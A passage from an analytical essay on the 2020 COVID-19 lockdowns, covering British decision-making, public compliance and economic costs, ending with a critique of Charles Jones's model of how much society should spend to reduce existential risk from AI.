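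Report 9 is often credited with or blamed for changing British policy, but the government saw its main comparison before the public did. On 14 March officials asked Ferguson's team for simple slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes that senior ministers saw them the next morning. By his account, ministers had already made the basic decision when the report came out. The report uses the word "lockdown" only once, and its strictest package was closer to the measures of 16 to 20 March than to the lockdown ordered on 23 March.

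Those measures came in quick succession:

| Date in March 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 | The government asks people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days |
| 16 | It asks everyone to avoid non-essential contact, and whole households to isolate for 14 days if one member has symptoms |
| 18 | It announces that schools in England will close to most children |
| 20 | It tells pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
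| 23 | Johnson tells people to stay at home, with a few exceptions |

On the last of these dates, SAGE concluded that infections had been doubling every three to five days, faster than it had thought, and that existing measures might not relieve hospitals in time, especially in London.

Ministers announced restrictions before they became law. They closed pubs and restaurants in England under regulations of 21 March, but those requiring people to stay at home took effect only on 26 March, three days after Johnson's broadcast. Both sets of regulations were made under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which in urgent cases lets a minister make rules first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. Parliament also passed a Coronavirus Act that week, but the English stay-at-home rules didn't depend on it. Britain therefore already had the necessary legal powers, as the United States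 had SCATANA in 2001, but hadn't planned to use them in this way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* found that confusion between advice and binding law undermined public trust and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible.

### What the delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main verdict on Britain's four governments was "too little, too late". Its chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 a lost month in her statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. According to the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the governments should have imposed the mandatory lockdown a week earlier, on or just after 16 March, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

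Hallett also concluded that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She still rejected the claim that the governments were wrong to order it, because by 23 March they had clear advice that without a lockdown, infections would cause an unacceptable loss of life. None of the four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown.

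The estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths came from modelling by Ferguson's team. Modellers usually fit an epidemic model to the actual admissions and deaths, then run it again with transmission falling earlier. The estimated reduction in deaths was 48%, which implies that about 48,000 people died in England's first wave.

If infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week, so taking the same measures a week earlier would prevent roughly 70% of them. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* similarly estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June, with 34,000 fewer deaths and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The Inquiry's figure is probably smaller because the advice of 16 March had already slowed the virus, leaving less for an earlier order to prevent.

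*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026, GB News) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, both long-standing critics of lockdowns, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right that nobody can observe how many people would have died under a lockdown that didn't happen. The exact figure deserves little confidence, partly because it came from a team whose own advice was among the events in question. It is much safer to conclude that locking down earlier would have prevented more infections, because any measure that slows a fast-growing epidemic does so if it starts sooner. Neither model can establish how much of the slowing required a legal order. If people would have stayed apart on advice alone, earlier advice might have saved many of the same lives, as the Inquiry partly concedes.

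### Copying the neighbours

In the United States, the power to order people indoors belongs mainly to the states. On 16 March, the day Report 9 appeared, the White House issued voluntary national guidelines, and several counties around San Francisco told residents to shelter in place. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, and New York announced its own the next day. By early April about forty states had one, but a few, including Iowa and the Dakotas, never issued one.

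Governments in very different situations acted within days of each other. To find out why, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as school closures and lockdowns (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). They examined whether the timing followed each country's own circumstances or what other governments had already done, and whether the strength of its democracy made a difference.

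Other countries' policies strongly influenced governments' decisions. *Follow my leader*, an account of the research by the Stockholm School of Economics, points out that OECD countries differed widely in their confirmed infections and deaths, the age of their populations and their intensive-care capacity. If governments had been responding mainly to these factors, the timing of their measures would have varied more. Stronger democracies were slower to close schools and workplaces, but also more likely to copy one another.

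The finding fits Ferguson's recollection well, though it doesn't prove that governments followed one another blindly. Confirmed infections were a poor measure of need in March 2020, since many countries, including Britain, were missing most of their cases. A government that knew its own figures were unreliable had good reason to watch a country whose epidemic was a week or two ahead. Governments can also act at similar times because they are responding to the same alarm, such as the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. It is hard to tell from a statistical study of adoption dates whether a government acted because others had or because it expected to be in their position within a fortnight.

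Britain seems to have drawn both conclusions from Italy. Reports from Italian doctors helped persuade Ferguson's team to double its estimate of the share of hospital patients who would need intensive care, from 15% to 30%, by 14 March. Officials could treat overwhelmed hospitals as a worst case when the idea came from a model, but that was harder once it was happening in a rich European country with good hospitals. Italy had also shown that an elected government could order people to stay at home. The crisis in its hospitals might have kept the lockdown from looking like an overreaction, and the lockdown might have shown other Europeans that they didn't simply have to endure such a crisis. If this was the MNM effect, much of the sense of threat behind it came from watching another country, as did the idea of how to react.

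### Sweden's choice

Sweden had the same information but decided differently. Its neighbours Denmark and Norway closed schools and many businesses in mid-March. Sweden moved secondary schools and universities to remote teaching, limited public gatherings to 50 people and advised everyone to keep their distance and work from home if they could. It kept schools for younger children, restaurants and most shops open, and never issued a general order to stay at home.

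Sweden's institutions partly explain why it did not impose a lockdown like Italy's. Ministers customarily leave such matters to expert agencies, and the Public Health Agency favoured advice that people could follow for a long time. The constitution has no provision for a civil state of emergency in peacetime, and the existing law on infectious diseases gave the government only limited power to close businesses or confine healthy people, so a lockdown would have required new legislation.

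Swedish experts also distrusted the forecast. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist, told UnHerd (2020) that Britain had been wrong to lock down and that the Imperial study was too pessimistic and "not very good". Ferguson replied in UnHerd that most epidemiologists agreed with him, that Britain's infection fatality rate was 0.8 to 0.9%, and that deaths and infections were still rising in Sweden while they fell in Britain. Later studies of Britain's first wave support Ferguson's estimate of the fatality rate.

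The two sides had been closer on strategy than this exchange suggests. Ferguson had raised the same worry with Downing Street on 10 March that lay behind the Swedish policy, that people couldn't keep up a lockdown until a vaccine came. According to an article that Martin quotes, Sweden disproved some of the worst fears about uncontrolled spread because people took precautions by themselves, but the alternative to lockdown was still a slow and brutal epidemic, not ordinary life. In 2022 Sweden's Corona Commission found that relying mainly on advice had been broadly right, but that the country should have taken stronger measures sooner, in February and March 2020.

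## Why did people accept the lockdowns?

The British advisers who expected the public to disobey a strict lockdown were wrong, and in Sweden many people kept their distance without one. Four explanations are common: people feared the virus, they were willing to give up rights for safety, they rallied behind their leaders, or they stayed at home because it protected them. All four can be true of the same person, and fear makes each of the others more likely. But they lead to different predictions about who would comply and when, and researchers gathered enough data in 2020 to check some of those predictions.

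### Fear of the virus

From the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how risky dozens of hazards were, from nuclear power and handguns to food colouring. People also said whether they chose to run each risk, whether they could control it, whether it killed many at once and whether scientists understood it. The answers fell into two main groups, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown risk". Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, while unknown risk covers those that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky a hazard seemed to ordinary people and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely, so they ranked nuclear power much lower than many laypeople did.

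In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related pattern he called "probability neglect". He argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would pay only somewhat more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance of one. The odds affected what they would pay far more when the threat was losing $20. Sunstein worried that such fear would push governments into costly measures against vivid but unlikely dangers, such as terrorism. On this account, people accepted lockdowns because they pictured dying in intensive care and gave little thought to how likely that was.

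The coronavirus easily fits Slovic's description of an unknown risk. It was new and invisible, and infected people could pass it on before they felt ill. It fits his description of a dread risk less clearly. Nobody chose the risk and it could kill, but about 99% of infected people survived, and the deaths were spread over weeks and months instead of happening all at once. Television footage from the hospitals of Lombardy probably made the danger much more vivid.

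The evidence for probability neglect is mixed. Americans cut their visits to shops more sharply where more of their neighbours had died, which suggests they did not ignore the odds completely. However, *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a modelling study of the first wave, mostly treated fear of infection as equal across the population, citing survey evidence. The risk of dying was many times greater for the old than for the young, so if young people were equally frightened, their fear did not reflect the odds, unless they were afraid for their grandparents.

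Alarm in March 2020 was a reasonable response for Britain as a whole, although probability neglect implies that people were too afraid. Britain faced a fatality rate near 1%, and NHS representatives had warned that hospitals could not cope if the government merely slowed the virus. Sunstein did think at first that the fear was excessive, writing in a Bloomberg column at the end of February that many people were more scared than they had reason to be. The fear that led Americans to drive instead of fly in late 2001 was less reasonable, because driving was more dangerous.

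Martin's suggestion in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* that disgust strengthened the reaction is speculation, and he cites no test of it.

### Giving up rights for safety

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 responses from two online surveys covering 15 countries. One survey reached about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries, from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. The other put more detailed questions to 13,352 people in seven countries, including China, between 30 March and 18 April 2020. For the main question, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in a crisis like the pandemic to protect the health and well-being of the whole society. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

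By that measure, an average of 77% of people were willing at the start of the pandemic. The share was highest in China, at 83%, and lowest in Japan, at 42%. In the United States it was about 61%.

Many people who agreed in principle to give up rights evidently wanted a large benefit in return for giving up a particular one. The researchers asked people how many of every 100 COVID-19 deaths a policy would have to prevent before they would support it. The average answer was 49 for letting the government track the phones of people who had tested positive, and 55 for letting it track everyone's.

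According to Alsan and colleagues, people give up a right once the danger they perceive exceeds a threshold, which varies with the person and the right. Support for a restriction can therefore rise because people see more danger or because they value the right less, and the surveys can't separate the two.

The surveys give good evidence that worry about the epidemic made people more willing to give up rights. Worried people were more willing throughout, but they may have differed from others in many ways. The researchers therefore looked at worry caused by something people hadn't chosen, the weekly number of COVID-19 deaths in their region. They allowed for the strictness of local policy and for general differences between regions and weeks. When a local surge in deaths increased worry by one standard deviation, it raised the share of people willing to give up their own rights by 10.5 percentage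 points. Someone one standard deviation above the average is more worried than roughly five people in six.

They also ran an experiment outside China. A random half of those who took the detailed survey saw screens that explained exponential growth, showed photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and described how distancing could relieve them. The same increase in worry, when the screens caused it, raised willingness by 16 points. It also lowered by about 11 the number of lives people required before they would support tracking the sick, and raised willingness to download a contact-tracing app by 22 points.

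The experiment's screens explained the remedy along with the danger, so some people may have become more willing because they now believed distancing worked, rather than because they were more afraid. The estimate from regional deaths doesn't have this problem, and it points in the same direction.

The timing of the surveys is a more serious problem for explaining why people first accepted lockdowns. By 30 March all of Italy had been under lockdown for three weeks and Britain for one, so people may have been approving of something they were already doing. The question's wording also encouraged agreement by mentioning the health of the whole society. To check whether the answers were sincere, the researchers gave a separate group real choices, such as whether to donate $1,000 of research money to a group that defends privacy, or to have a petition against lockdowns advertised. The choices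 matched the answers fairly well, so people were not just giving polite answers.

People with less money and education were less willing to give up rights. In the detailed survey, the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. The gaps by income and education remained when the researchers compared people who were equally worried about health. Lockdowns were also easier for people who could work from home, though the surveys don't show how much of the gap this explains.

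Political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver had found a similar pattern in a national survey after the September 2001 attacks. The more threatened Americans felt, the less they supported civil liberties. Black respondents were much less willing than white respondents to trade civil liberties for security. People who distrusted the federal government were also less willing, however threatened they felt. Liberals defended civil liberties more than conservatives did, but moved towards the conservative position when they felt threatened. In 2020, Democrats were readier than Republicans to give up rights, and the gap between the parties again narrowed as worry increased.

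Party loyalties therefore influenced which restrictions people resisted, but fear weakened the resistance in both crises. The comparison has limits, because a lockdown changed nearly everybody's daily life, while much of what Americans debated after 2001, such as wider surveillance, hardly affected most people's.

### Rallying behind leaders

A rally effect is a rise in support for leaders and institutions at the start of a crisis. President Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51% just before 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. Lockdowns would not necessarily produce the same effect. Bækgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rallying around the flag in times of Covid-19* that a lockdown, unlike a war or a terrorist attack, is a political decision that immediately damages the economy. People might have blamed their leaders for the damage.

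Public support for government grew in several countries early in the pandemic. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* summarises earlier research which found that even unemployed Danes expressed more trust in political institutions during the first three weeks of their country's lockdown, and that New Zealanders became more satisfied with their government during the first 18 days of theirs. In Germany, average trust in political institutions rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 4 in the first year of the pandemic, according to the University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust*.

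Researchers disagree about whether leaders gained support because of the lockdowns or because of the epidemic. If lockdowns themselves win support, a government has less to fear from ordering one, but leaders might have become more popular whatever they ordered if people were responding to the danger.

Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* that the lockdowns themselves increased political support. By chance, they were running a web survey in 15 western European countries from 2 March to 3 April, when seven of those countries locked down. People received their invitations and replied on different days, so those who answered just before a lockdown closely resembled those who answered just after it. Support for the party of the prime minister or president was about 4 points higher after the lockdown. Trust in government and satisfaction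 with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the full scale.

To separate the effect of the lockdown from that of the epidemic, Bol and colleagues controlled for the number of COVID-19 deaths to date and a steady trend over time. Neither had a clear effect on support, and nor did school and workplace closures. The researchers did not ask people about their motives, but concluded from the results that people had understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that ordered them.

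Schraff, in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2020), reached the opposite conclusion with a Dutch household survey from the same month. His main change was to allow a curved trend in trust over time. Suppose that trust was flat in early March, climbed for ten days as the news got worse and then levelled off, and that a lockdown happened to begin in the middle of the climb. A straight trend can't fit this pattern, so part of the climb shows up as an effect of the lockdown. With a curved trend, the lockdown effect disappeared, but the effect of rising infections remained. The usual influences on political trust also predicted it less well as cases rose. Schraff thinks that anxious people stop evaluating institutions in the usual way and cling to them for safety.

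Another Dutch study supports Bol and colleagues. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* followed 2,219 people and estimated that the measures raised trust in government by 18%. But the measures applied to the whole country, just as infections were rising fast, so no Dutch household experienced that stage of the epidemic without them. The studies also disagree on when the Dutch lockdown began. This one puts the measures in mid-March, while Bol and colleagues use 24 March. The news changed daily that month, so researchers whose dates differ by more than a week are unlikely to settle what caused the rise in trust by looking for a jump on a particular day.

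Hegewald and Schraff found in *Who rallies around the flag* that older people in the Netherlands rallied more than younger ones. This fits Schraff's explanation, because older people were in more danger. But infections don't always raise trust. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that 28% of people in England had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in the government to control the virus around New Year 2021, when cases were highest, compared with 44% in late March 2021, when cases were lowest. By then the public had months of government decisions to judge, so fear may raise trust only at the beginning.

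The increases of 3 or 4 points that Bol and colleagues measured are too small to explain why most of a population stayed at home, whatever caused them. The trust people already had may have mattered more. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, found evidence that trusting people complied more. One exception was in the United States, where high trust among neighbours could go with lower compliance if most of the community opposed the rules.

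*Ask not what your country can do for you* (2023) found that Europeans whom the financial crisis of 2007–08 had left more suspicious of institutions reduced their movements more than others at the start of the lockdowns. The study attributes this to people protecting themselves because they didn't expect the government to do it. Trust may have done more to help people cope than to keep them at home. Roccato, Colloca and colleagues (2021), in *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust*, surveyed 1,070 Italian adults three times and found that those whose trust in institutions had grown became less anxious.

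### Staying at home for one's own sake

If people stayed at home mainly to protect themselves, many would have done so without an order. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) estimated how many, using location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses, mostly shops, restaurants, personal services and places of entertainment. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April 2020.

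The outbreaks that led officials to issue stay-at-home orders also frightened customers. A simple comparison of places with and without an order, which suggests that the orders cut visits to businesses by about half, therefore mixes the two effects. To separate them, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on opposite sides of a state or county border. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, never did. People on both sides faced much the same epidemic in any given week, so the remaining difference in visits should reflect the order.

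The difference was small, with orders accounting for about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall. The estimate was about the same when the two sides had imposed orders at different times as when one side had never imposed any. Customers didn't seem to be crossing the border to avoid the rules, since the average distance they travelled to a business didn't increase.

Several other patterns suggest that customers were trying not to catch the virus. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths. At the lowest point, visits were down by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry but by only about 45% at the quietest fifth, so customers seem to have been avoiding crowds. Lifting the orders in the spring also brought back few customers, about 5%. In a later update, Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits recovered by about 8% where states lifted their orders in the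 summer of 2020, and fell by about 9% where states brought back orders or advisories in the autumn and winter.

Restrictions on particular businesses had larger effects. Limits on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% but raised visits to food shops by nearly as much, so they changed where people went more than whether they went out.

These figures may understate governments' influence on behaviour, because the comparison measures only what an order added on one side of a border. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Iowa, or a warning from Washington alarmed everyone, the method counts their response as private caution. It also leaves out factories and most office work. The estimate may not apply to Italy or Spain, where police stopped people to check why they were out.

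International evidence is less clear. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, compared economic growth in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. With some statistical methods, they found that the fatality rate, their proxy for voluntary distancing, was an important influence on growth. With others, they found that the strictness of the lockdown mattered more. One study reviewed by Goolsbee and Syverson found that employment in South Korea collapsed where outbreaks were large, although the government imposed no large lockdown. Another attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies, but could not rule out that the fall had begun before the policies.

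One reader of Martin's essay pointed to self-interest, calling isolation "very selfishly effective". The reader thought this would also explain why most governments did not react this way in January and February, and concluded that the MNM effect might fail for dangers with a different structure. Goolsbee and Syverson's results support the point about self-interest. Millions of Americans did most of what a lockdown would have required before anyone ordered one, or in places where nobody ever did, so accepting the order meant giving up less than it seemed to.

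Self-interest explains only some of what people accepted. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the reduction in their own risk. They don't fully count the harm of infecting others, so he sees a sound economic case for restrictions stricter than people would choose for themselves. Even a selfish person has reason to support such restrictions, because they keep other people at home. Self-interest less easily explains why healthy young adults obeyed when they had little to fear from the virus, though some were no doubt worried about fines or what the neighbours would think.

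The surveys don't establish how much people were acting for others. In the weekly survey, Alsan and colleagues measured worry by averaging respondents' concern for their own health, the elderly and the health system, so someone worried mainly about themselves could get the same score as someone worried mainly about a grandmother.

### Which explanations hold up

Fear of infection is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in both people's behavior and their answers to researchers, and it rose and fell with the local danger. Good evidence also indicates that self-protection explains most of the early fall in visits to American businesses. It is less certain that self-protection explains obedience in countries with stricter orders, or among people at little risk.

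Alsan and colleagues make a convincing case that worry makes people more willing to give up rights. The surveys started too late to show whether this willingness came before the lockdowns and so helped make them possible. Support for leaders rose slightly, but the cause is disputed. Probability neglect may explain some of the fear among people at low risk, though concern for their relatives would explain it equally well. Disgust may have strengthened the reaction, but this is conjecture.

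## What did the lockdowns cost, and who paid?

Fear helps explain why people stayed at home in 2020, but many could also afford to, because governments replaced much of the income they lost. Americans as a whole had more money to spend that year than the year before, even though the economy shrank. The losses were still large, and they fell most heavily on people who couldn't do their jobs from home.

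### The loss of output

After adjustment for inflation, American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, fell by 2.1% in 2020 and grew by 6.2% in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025). World output fell by 2.7% and then grew by 6.6%, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The October 2020 edition had forecast a larger fall of 4.4% for that year.

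These figures understate the loss, because most economies would otherwise have grown. If American GDP had grown by 2% in 2020, somewhat less than it grew in 2019, it would have been about 4% higher than it was.

Britain lost much more. Output fell 19.9% in the second quarter of 2020, according to the Office for National Statistics, or ONS (2026). Based on its quarterly figures, output averaged about 10% below its late-2019 level over the whole year, and didn't pass that level until the last quarter of 2021.

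The fall in UK output in 2020 was hard to measure. The ONS first estimated it at 9.9%, later lowered the figure to 9.3%, and then raised it to 11.0%, the largest fall since 1709, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *UK economy shrank record 11% in 2020, worst since 1709* (2022). Part of the gap between Britain and other countries arose because British statisticians counted cancelled lessons and operations as lost output more fully than most others did.

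### Orders, caution and the disease

Lockdowns caused only part of this. ONS's *UK National Accounts, The Blue Book* (2021) attributes the British fall to both public health restrictions and voluntary distancing, without separating their effects.

Goolsbee and Syverson compared neighbouring American counties and found that stay-at-home orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of a 60-point fall in visits to businesses. In its October 2020 report, the IMF compared many countries and found that lockdowns and voluntary distancing had contributed about equally to the recession, though voluntary distancing mattered more in rich countries. The two results are compatible because American orders were mild by international standards.

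Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home, but its economy still shrank by about 2% in 2020, much like Denmark's, partly because Swedish exporters lost customers in countries that had locked down. U.S. exports of services, which include spending by foreign tourists and students, also fell, by 17.3%, more because of travel bans and fear of flying than because of state stay-at-home orders.

Lockdown orders therefore probably caused a substantial part of the loss where they were strict, and a smaller part in the United States. Nobody has a reliable figure for the loss caused by the orders alone. A government that issued none would have avoided some of the loss, but more people would have fallen ill.

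### What made the loss bearable

Americans' real disposable income, meaning income after tax and adjusted for inflation, rose by 6.4% in 2020, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The increase came from federal payments. The CARES Act of March 2020 paid most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible unemployed workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work.

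Congress also lent about $800 billion to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program, and the government forgave most of the loans. The program resembled the 2001 airline rescue on a much larger scale. It was poorly targeted. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to business owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers.

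The British government paid employers to keep idle staff, covering 80% of each employee's wages up to £2,500 a month. This furlough scheme supported 11.7 million jobs over eighteen months and cost about £70 billion. According to Rappler (2020), the IMF credited government aid on this scale with keeping economies from falling further.

Governments borrowed most of the money. The American federal deficit and British public borrowing both reached about 15% of GDP, the highest in either country since the Second World War. Borrowing so much was easier than usual because many households had little to spend their income on and so saved more of it. The ONS (2025) calls this "forced" saving and finds it mostly in the periods of restrictions in 2020 and 2021. Central banks also bought huge quantities of government bonds, which kept interest rates low.

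The relief postponed part of the cost. American consumer prices rose by 6.5% in 2022, and real disposable income fell by 5.6% as the payments ended and prices climbed. Economists disagree about how much of the inflation came from relief spending and how much from scarce goods and expensive energy. Either way, people agreed to the spring 2020 lockdowns before they felt most of the financial consequences.

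Remote work also limited the damage. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what American workers do in each occupation to rule out jobs that can't be done from home, such as those that require working outdoors every day or operating vehicles and machinery. They found that 37% of jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs accounted for 46% of all wages because they tend to pay well. The share of jobs that could be done from home was above 40% in Britain and Sweden but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey.

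This is an estimate of how many people could have worked from home, not of how many did. It helps explain why closing most offices reduced output by much less than you would expect from the number of empty desks. Americans also shifted their spending in 2020, buying 5.8% less in services and 4.7% more in goods. A society loses less by stopping an activity when it has a substitute ready, and by 2020 many offices already had laptops, broadband and video calls.

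### Who carried the burden

The people who lost their jobs were mostly those who could not work from home. In a Federal Reserve survey from April 2020, 39% of people who had been working in February and lived in households earning under $40,000 had lost a job or been furloughed by early April, compared with 13% in households earning over $100,000. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, found that low earners were about seven times as likely as high earners to work in a sector the government had shut, and that employees under 25 were about two and a half times as likely as older ones. Many other low-paid workers, in food shops, warehouses and care homes, kept their jobs but ran a higher risk of infection.

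Lockdowns were therefore harder on poorer people, who were also less willing to give up rights, according to the surveys by Alsan and colleagues. In the United States, relief payments made up for much of the lost income. The Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts such payments, fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020.

Governments could not compensate children in the same way. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared Dutch primary pupils' test results before and after an eight-week school closure in 2020 and found that pupils made little or no progress at home. The losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. The Netherlands had a short closure and excellent internet access, so pupils in most countries probably did worse. The IMF warned that lost schooling would be among the pandemic's lasting economic harms (The Independent,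 October 2020).

People in poor countries were less able to work remotely, and their governments were less able to borrow. The World Bank estimates that the number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million in 2020. Old people gained most from slowing the virus, so the young and the low-paid gave up a great deal to protect others, often without being asked whether they were willing.

### Putting a price on risk

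Economists typically use the value of a statistical life to judge whether a sacrifice like this is worth making. It is the amount that a large group of people would together pay to lower their risks enough to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though nobody would know whose. The figure applies to small changes in risk, so it doesn't measure how much money someone would accept to be killed. Researchers often infer it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

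American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, compares this with American GDP per person, which is about $86,000 a year. People can value avoiding that risk at more than a year's income because it protects all their remaining years, perhaps forty for a typical adult. If the danger lies ten or twenty years ahead, Jones reasons, they could spread the payment over that time at 5 to 10% of income a year.

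He finds the pandemic response encouraging. He estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that comparable spending could be worthwhile. In a 2020 paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would otherwise kill 0.44% of people.

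### Jones's model

The model has one representative person, who divides an income between consumption and spending to reduce the danger. After about ten years, there is a single moment of risk, when everyone either dies or survives to enjoy the rest of their life. Spending more on safety reduces consumption now but improves the chance of survival. The person should increase this spending until the last dollar brings as much satisfaction through added safety as it would through consumption.

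Jones rearranges this condition into a formula. If *s* is the share of income to spend on safety, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess. He assumes a 1% risk and values remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of income.

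The full model treats effectiveness in more detail. Jones assumes in his baseline that no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

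| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, such as a risk between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, even though the simulated people cared only about themselves. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

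In 33.1% of the main runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth spending, typically because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. A baseline risk of 0.1% would be enough. The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is pointless.

Jones became slightly more cautious as he revised the paper. In January 2025 he wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most of his scenarios. In March he wrote that it "can be justified". One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

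### Does the calculation hold up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person at current incomes. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of payments when he calculates how much risk the spending removes, but he weighs the lost consumption against a value of life measured in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. Converting the value of life to ten-year units makes it a tenth as large, and the best amount to spend in the baseline drops to zero. The 8.1% average comes from the same equations, so it would fall sharply too.

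The case for spending is stronger if the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a 5% risk and consistent units, the optimal spending in his model is about 8% of GDP a year. A 1% risk is not enough to make a strong case for spending on this scale unless safety measures work much better than Jones assumes. Otherwise, the risk has to be several per cent.

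The pandemic comparison also has weaknesses. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is "little sense" that the 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% mortality rate also reflects the precautions Americans took, but the relevant benefit was the additional deaths those precautions prevented. Imperial projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody acted, nearly 0.7% of the population.

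Gilson attributes the 4% loss to lockdowns and other public health measures, but in the paper Jones writes that individuals cut back their own activity, which fits the evidence better. Voters had not considered and approved a 4% loss. The average household also did not feel a loss of that size that year, because government payments more than replaced the missing income.

The largest gap is between what people should pay and what they will. Jones's model has only one decision-maker, so nobody in it can leave the cost to others or object to carrying an unfair share. Real AI companies can do both. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing whatever the others do, even though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI systems run on and spending the revenue on safety research.

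Even if people did pay, they would be paying for safer AI rather than a shutdown, since the 2025 model assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much to spend on reducing its risks. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that if AI also helped people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking, because giving up the technology would then mean shorter lives as well as less money.

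## How long did the willingness last?

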